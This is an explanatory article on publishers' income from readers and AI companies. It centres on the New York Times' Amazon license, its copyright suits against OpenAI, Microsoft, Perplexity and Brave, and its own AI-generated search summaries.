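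## How do publishers earn money from readers and from AI companies, and where does the Times stand?

News publishers earn money from readers through subscriptions, advertising and events, and some AI companies now pay them to use the same articles. The Times earns most of its revenue from subscribers. It also licenses its work to Amazon and is suing several other companies that it accuses of using its articles without permission.

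| Source of income | Who pays, and for what | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions | Readers, for continued access | Free AI answers that are good enough |
| Advertising | Advertisers, often for each view or click | Fewer visits |
| Events and sponsorship | Attendees and sponsors | A brand that few people care about |
| AI licensing | An AI company, for agreed uses of a publisher's material | A court ruling that it needs no permission |
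| Payment per crawl | An AI company, each time its crawler fetches a page | Crawlers that hide who they are |
| Marketplaces | AI companies, through a service that lists many publishers' terms | Too few buyers |

With payment per crawl, the publisher's server answers a crawler with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Suppose a newspaper charges one cent each time a crawler fetches a story, and an AI company uses that story to answer 10,000 questions. The company pays $100 if it fetches the story for every answer, but only one cent if it fetches the story once and keeps a copy. A publisher that charges per crawl therefore also needs a rule on storage, which a license can set.

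A publisher also has to know who is crawling its site. Three House members introduced a bill in late July 2026 that would require AI crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose and set a fine of $53,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They say licensing deals are still mostly custom-made and unlikely to fully replace lost income from referrals, advertising and affiliate links. Their doubt about replacing that income deserves weight because it runs against the interests of Cloudflare, which profits from this market.

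### People Inc.'s second quarter

People Inc. shows how a publisher can lose visitors and still grow. In the second quarter of 2025, income tied to visits made up 61% of its digital revenue. A year later that income was flat, while the rest had grown 16%, Digiday reports. For every $100 of digital revenue in the earlier quarter, the change looks like this:

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
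| Income tied to visits | $61.00 | $61.00 | 0% |
| Other digital income | $39.00 | $45.24 | +16% |
| Total | $100.00 | $106.24 | +6% |
| Visits to main brands (indexed) | 100 | 78 | −22% |

Flat income from 22% fewer visits means each visit earned about 28% more (1 / 0.78 = 1.28). This figure is approximate because the visit count covers only the company's main brands. Advertisers may have paid more, or the lost visits may have been the least valuable.

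That can't continue indefinitely. If visits fell another 22% and income per visit stopped rising, the $61 would shrink to about $48. Other income would then have to grow by 30%, almost twice as fast as before, to keep total income from falling.

The quarter is also weak evidence that AI companies can make up the difference. "Other" income includes events, sponsorships, email, social media ads, an ad-targeting tool and licensing, and the published figures do not list AI licensing separately. Digiday attributes the stability mainly to selling advertisers packages that combine several of these.

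### Can AI income replace lost visits?

USA Today Co. has a greater need for new income. In the second quarter of 2026, its digital advertising fell 9.2% and it lost 22 million monthly visitors, PPC Land reports. The company hopes its new page formats for AI systems will attract licensing deals. Kara Chiles told Digiday the formats could also make its reporting easier to find in AI answers.

The two aims can conflict. Making a page easier for paying AI companies to use also makes it easier for those that don't pay, unless the publisher blocks them. Chatbots send publishers few readers, so being cited in more answers may not bring many.

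Executives disagree about how much to expect from AI companies. Nina Gould, the chief innovation officer of Forbes, expects publishers to eventually close the gap between their old income and the new income from AI companies, but thinks they first need a common way to set prices. Jon Roberts of People Inc. told Digiday that "anything from AI should be incremental, not a replacement."

Roberts's view is the safer one to budget on. In *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, the Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, estimated that payments to everyone whose work goes into AI models come to less than half of 1% of private American AI investment, which was nearly $350 billion in 2025. That would be less than $1.75 billion for newspapers, authors, musicians and everyone else combined, though the estimate is rough because most deals are secret. He added that the vast majority of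 news publishers expect no significant income from AI companies.

A publisher that turns down one large AI company also has few others to approach. According to a court brief cited by PPC Land, three companies earn 88% of the revenue from selling software access to AI models.

Some publishers also earn money by helping advertisers appear in AI answers. One head of search optimization told Digiday that this work is "a serious moneymaker". Publishers can earn this income without an AI company agreeing to pay them, but it depends on AI search growing.

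### The Times's income

The Times had 13.76 million subscribers at the end of the third quarter of 2026, of whom 13.22 million were digital-only, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026). Digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million that quarter, up 14.6% from a year earlier, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). That was 55% of the company's $768.5 million in revenue, and about $32 per digital-only subscriber. Net income rose 19.2% to $97.4 million.

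The Times wants 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027. To get there, it needs to add about 250,000 each quarter, and it has added more than that in each of the last five quarters. It added 420,000 in the third quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than the 460,000 that PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains* (2026) gives for the same quarter of 2025.

The Times's results do not appear to have suffered from AI so far. Its digital advertising grew 20.7% in the second quarter, while USA Today Co.'s shrank. Meredith Kopit Levien, the chief executive, told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that the company had known for most of a decade that it needed more control over its relationship with readers, and so had relied less on other platforms. Wirecutter is more exposed because many of its readers come from search, and AI is reducing that traffic.

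### The Amazon license and the $4,000 article

The Times has disclosed very little about its license with Amazon. It reports licensing revenue in the same category as affiliate income, books, television, film and commercial printing. Revenue in that category grew 7.1% in the second quarter of 2026, and higher licensing revenue helped it grow again in the third. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from Amazon, or how much the 22.5% share of AI training income that the Guild wants would be worth.

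Kopit Levien has said that an acceptable deal must fit with a growing business, let the publisher control how the AI company uses its work, and pay a fair price. The first condition could mean holding back recent articles, or allowing an AI company to train on articles but not to answer questions from them. Control is harder to secure because, as PPC Land points out, a company cannot simply remove an article from a model after training on it. A publisher that discovers a breach may therefore be able to get compensation but not have its article removed from the model.

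Kopit Levien told the podcast that the Times had spent close to $2 billion in the previous year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. She argued that AI companies, which spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on staff, computing and power, should take the same approach to what they call data.

The $4,000 figure shows that reporting is expensive, but it is a poor guide to price because it averages photographs with six-month investigations. Subscribers and advertisers have also already paid for the work, so a license can be profitable without covering the work's full cost. At the invented price of one cent per crawl, crawlers would have to fetch an average work 400,000 times to cover $4,000. What an AI company will pay depends more on how much the article improves its product and whether the company can get the same information elsewhere.

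### The suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI products. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now has the case, along with about a dozen similar ones. The main question is whether the copying was fair use, an exception in American law that lets people use copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for it.

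On 4 September 2026, both companies and a group of five news organizations, including the Times, asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. He had not ruled by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. The Justice Department had backed OpenAI in a 1 September filing, which Stein does not have to follow. The department wrote that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (Richer, 2026).

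In the copyright case, OpenAI relies heavily on how rarely ChatGPT repeats articles. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 verbatim copies, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in the conversations. Using more than 250 million prompts of their own, they got the models to reproduce parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue.

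Those figures address the complaint about copied sentences, but they are much less relevant to lost readers, because a chatbot can give someone all they wanted from an article without repeating any of its wording. Copyright protects wording and not facts, so a newspaper can lose a visit to a paraphrase that infringes nothing. Much of the case depends on this gap between the harm publishers fear and the harm copyright law covers.

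The evidence on lost readers is weak on both sides. An economist working for OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites as much as before. OpenAI also points to the Times's growth, which is weaker evidence because the paper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The publishers cite Microsoft's records, which show people clicking through to their sites less from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, but the numbers are redacted in the public version of the filing. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers also withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

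The size of any damages depends heavily on what counts as one work. The Times claims 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, and the publishers want damages for each article instead of each issue of a newspaper. At the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, the Times would receive $4.5 billion if every article counted, or about $26 million if only the roughly 35,000 daily issues in that period did. These totals apply only if the Times wins on everything, and OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' articles.

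Owen reports that the Times spent $3.8 million on the case in the third quarter, or 0.5% of its revenue. It has spent $36.7 million on lawsuits over generative AI since it began reporting the cost separately in 2024. The Times can easily afford this, unlike most newspapers.

### The suits against Perplexity and Brave

In December 2025 the Times sued Perplexity, an AI search company. One of the suit's main exhibits is Perplexity's slogan "skip the links", according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). The Times says the slogan openly invites people not to visit the sites whose work Perplexity uses.

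Perplexity asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss some of the claims. It argued that the Times and the Chicago Tribune had failed to identify infringing answers for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). In May the newspapers replied that Perplexity can't blame users for what its system generates, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Judge Loretta Preska had not yet ruled on the request at that point.

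The newest suit, filed on 2 November 2026, is against Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine. Brave sells access to an index of more than 30 billion pages, and the Times says AI companies use it to get journalism they have not licensed. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint names Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. Publishers also allege that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, which they would need to refuse it in robots.txt.

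The Brave case may matter as much to the licensing market as the larger case. If an AI company can legally buy a copy of an article from a search index, it has less reason to buy a license from the newspaper.

### Sulzberger on permission and payment

Sulzberger made the Times's argument to an international congress of news publishers in Marseille in 2026. He said AI companies pay for the engineers, chips and electricity they need to build their models, but take the data, much of it copyrighted, "without consent or compensation". He argued that publishers should decide whether and how others use their work. He also said they should be paid for it, because otherwise there will be less original reporting, which would eventually make the AI products worse too.

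The best reply is that training a model on an article, unlike using electricity or chips, doesn't leave less for others, and that copyright has never given owners control over every use. Anyone may read the Times, learn a fact and repeat it, and Times reporters learn from other people's work in the same way.

On this view, training is a kind of analysis that never shows the articles to the public. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this "non-expressive use". The Justice Department takes a similar position and wants courts to judge training separately from what a model shows its users, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*. Under that approach, a publisher could still sue over an answer that replaces its article. In 2025, two federal courts in California found that training was fair use in the cases before them. But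 the Times argues that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI answers competed with their work.

This reply is strong on training but much weaker on fetching. When ChatGPT fetches pages to answer a question, the model learns nothing lasting from them. It only answers one reader, who might otherwise have visited the newspaper. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, also distinguishes between the two. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

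OpenAI and the publishers disagree about whether OpenAI needed permission to copy articles or publishers had to refuse it. OpenAI announced its browsing crawler in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper did not fully block the crawler until April 2024. OpenAI argues that this delay amounted to permission for copies made in between. The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they had objected in other ways, including in their terms of use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers' position is fairer, since failing to block a crawler is not the same as agreeing to be copied. But Google won an earlier case on similar grounds, so OpenAI's argument is not frivolous.

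The publishers argue that the copying was unjustified because OpenAI's and Microsoft's experts admit that the models did not need news to develop general abilities. This argument could hurt the publishers in negotiations, because if the experts are right, a license to train on old articles may not be worth much. Current news may be worth more, since a model cannot learn today's events from last year's text. That may help explain why OpenAI has made deals with more than 20 publications while telling a court that it needs no permission to train.

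### Is the Times being inconsistent?

OpenAI writes that the Times's lawsuit is "inconsistent with even their own use of this technology", citing a Pulitzer-winning story that the newsroom produced with OpenAI's help. This criticism is about the paper's use of AI in general, not the search page. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also sought more than 80,000 logs from an internal AI tool at the Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times’ Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025). They wanted to show that OpenAI's models have uses that don't infringe copyright. The Times called the logs irrelevant, and the court declined to make the paper hand them over.

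The Times's test is consistent with its position on copyright. It objects to other companies using its articles without permission, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to summarize articles it owns. A copyright owner can also license a work to one company and still sue another for using it without permission.

Ownership is the one complication, because the Times's archive goes back to 1851 and contains a lot of work by people who were not on staff. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases without permission. The Times may well have the rights it needs, but its position would look weak if the search page summarized work it had no right to use this way.

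Although the Times publishes AI summaries, it could also argue without contradiction that such summaries replace articles. When a summary on the Times's page satisfies a reader, the paper loses an article view but keeps the reader, whereas it may lose both if the summary appears in ChatGPT. The test could still weaken the Times's argument if it shows that summaries lead people to read more articles, since OpenAI would surely like to cite that data.

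The choice of model, which the Times has not disclosed, is a harder problem. If the model's maker trained it on unlicensed journalism, the Times is paying for a product of what Sulzberger calls "brazen theft". In the Brave dispute, a lawyer for the other newspapers said, "Buying stolen goods secondhand doesn’t make them legitimate." He does not represent the Times, but by that principle it matters what the search page's model was trained on. The paper could reply that it wants AI companies to pay for the material they use, not to shut down, and that almost every capable model was trained on some unlicensed material. That is a reasonable defense of using the technology, though it is hard to reconcile with the word "theft".

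The Times is most open to criticism on accuracy. In Marseille, Sulzberger complained that AI companies "don’t track or correct" their errors, and said that his own colleagues used AI "with humans making the decisions". Within about three months, the Times was showing readers summaries that no editor had checked, and it has not explained how it corrects them. In November, Kopit Levien still named "human-made journalism" as one of the company's advantages. This makes it harder for the Times to present itself as the careful alternative to a chatbot, though it doesn't weaken the copyright case.

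### How summaries could help a subscription business

The Times has not given a business reason for the summaries, so its motive can only be inferred from its finances and its leaders' other statements.

Sulzberger advised publishers to "be a destination first", meaning that readers should come to them directly instead of through someone else's platform. A search page that answers questions fits this advice. Subscribers can now ask a chatbot what happened in a trial last spring, and each time that works, the subscription seems a little less necessary. They have less reason to leave if the Times's own page answers just as quickly.

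A small drop in cancellations would be worth millions of dollars a year to the Times. A digital subscriber brings in about $32 a quarter, or roughly $128 a year. If summaries kept 1% of digital subscribers from cancelling, the Times would retain about 132,000 people and $17 million a year that it would otherwise have lost. Nobody outside the company knows whether the effect would be close to that large. Summaries could also increase cancellations if people read fewer articles and gradually lose the habit.

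Summaries could also make the archive more valuable. Sulzberger says it holds 20 million works from over 175 years, and most subscribers will never see more than a tiny part of it. The Times has already paid to produce that material, so when readers use more of it, the only added cost is running the search.

The case for summaries is weaker for people who don't subscribe. The Times lets them sample its work and then asks them to pay, so a free summary could give away the answer that would have persuaded them to subscribe. The paper takes the same risk when it licenses articles to an AI company. It could limit full summaries to subscribers and show everyone else a sentence and the links, which would give people another reason to subscribe.
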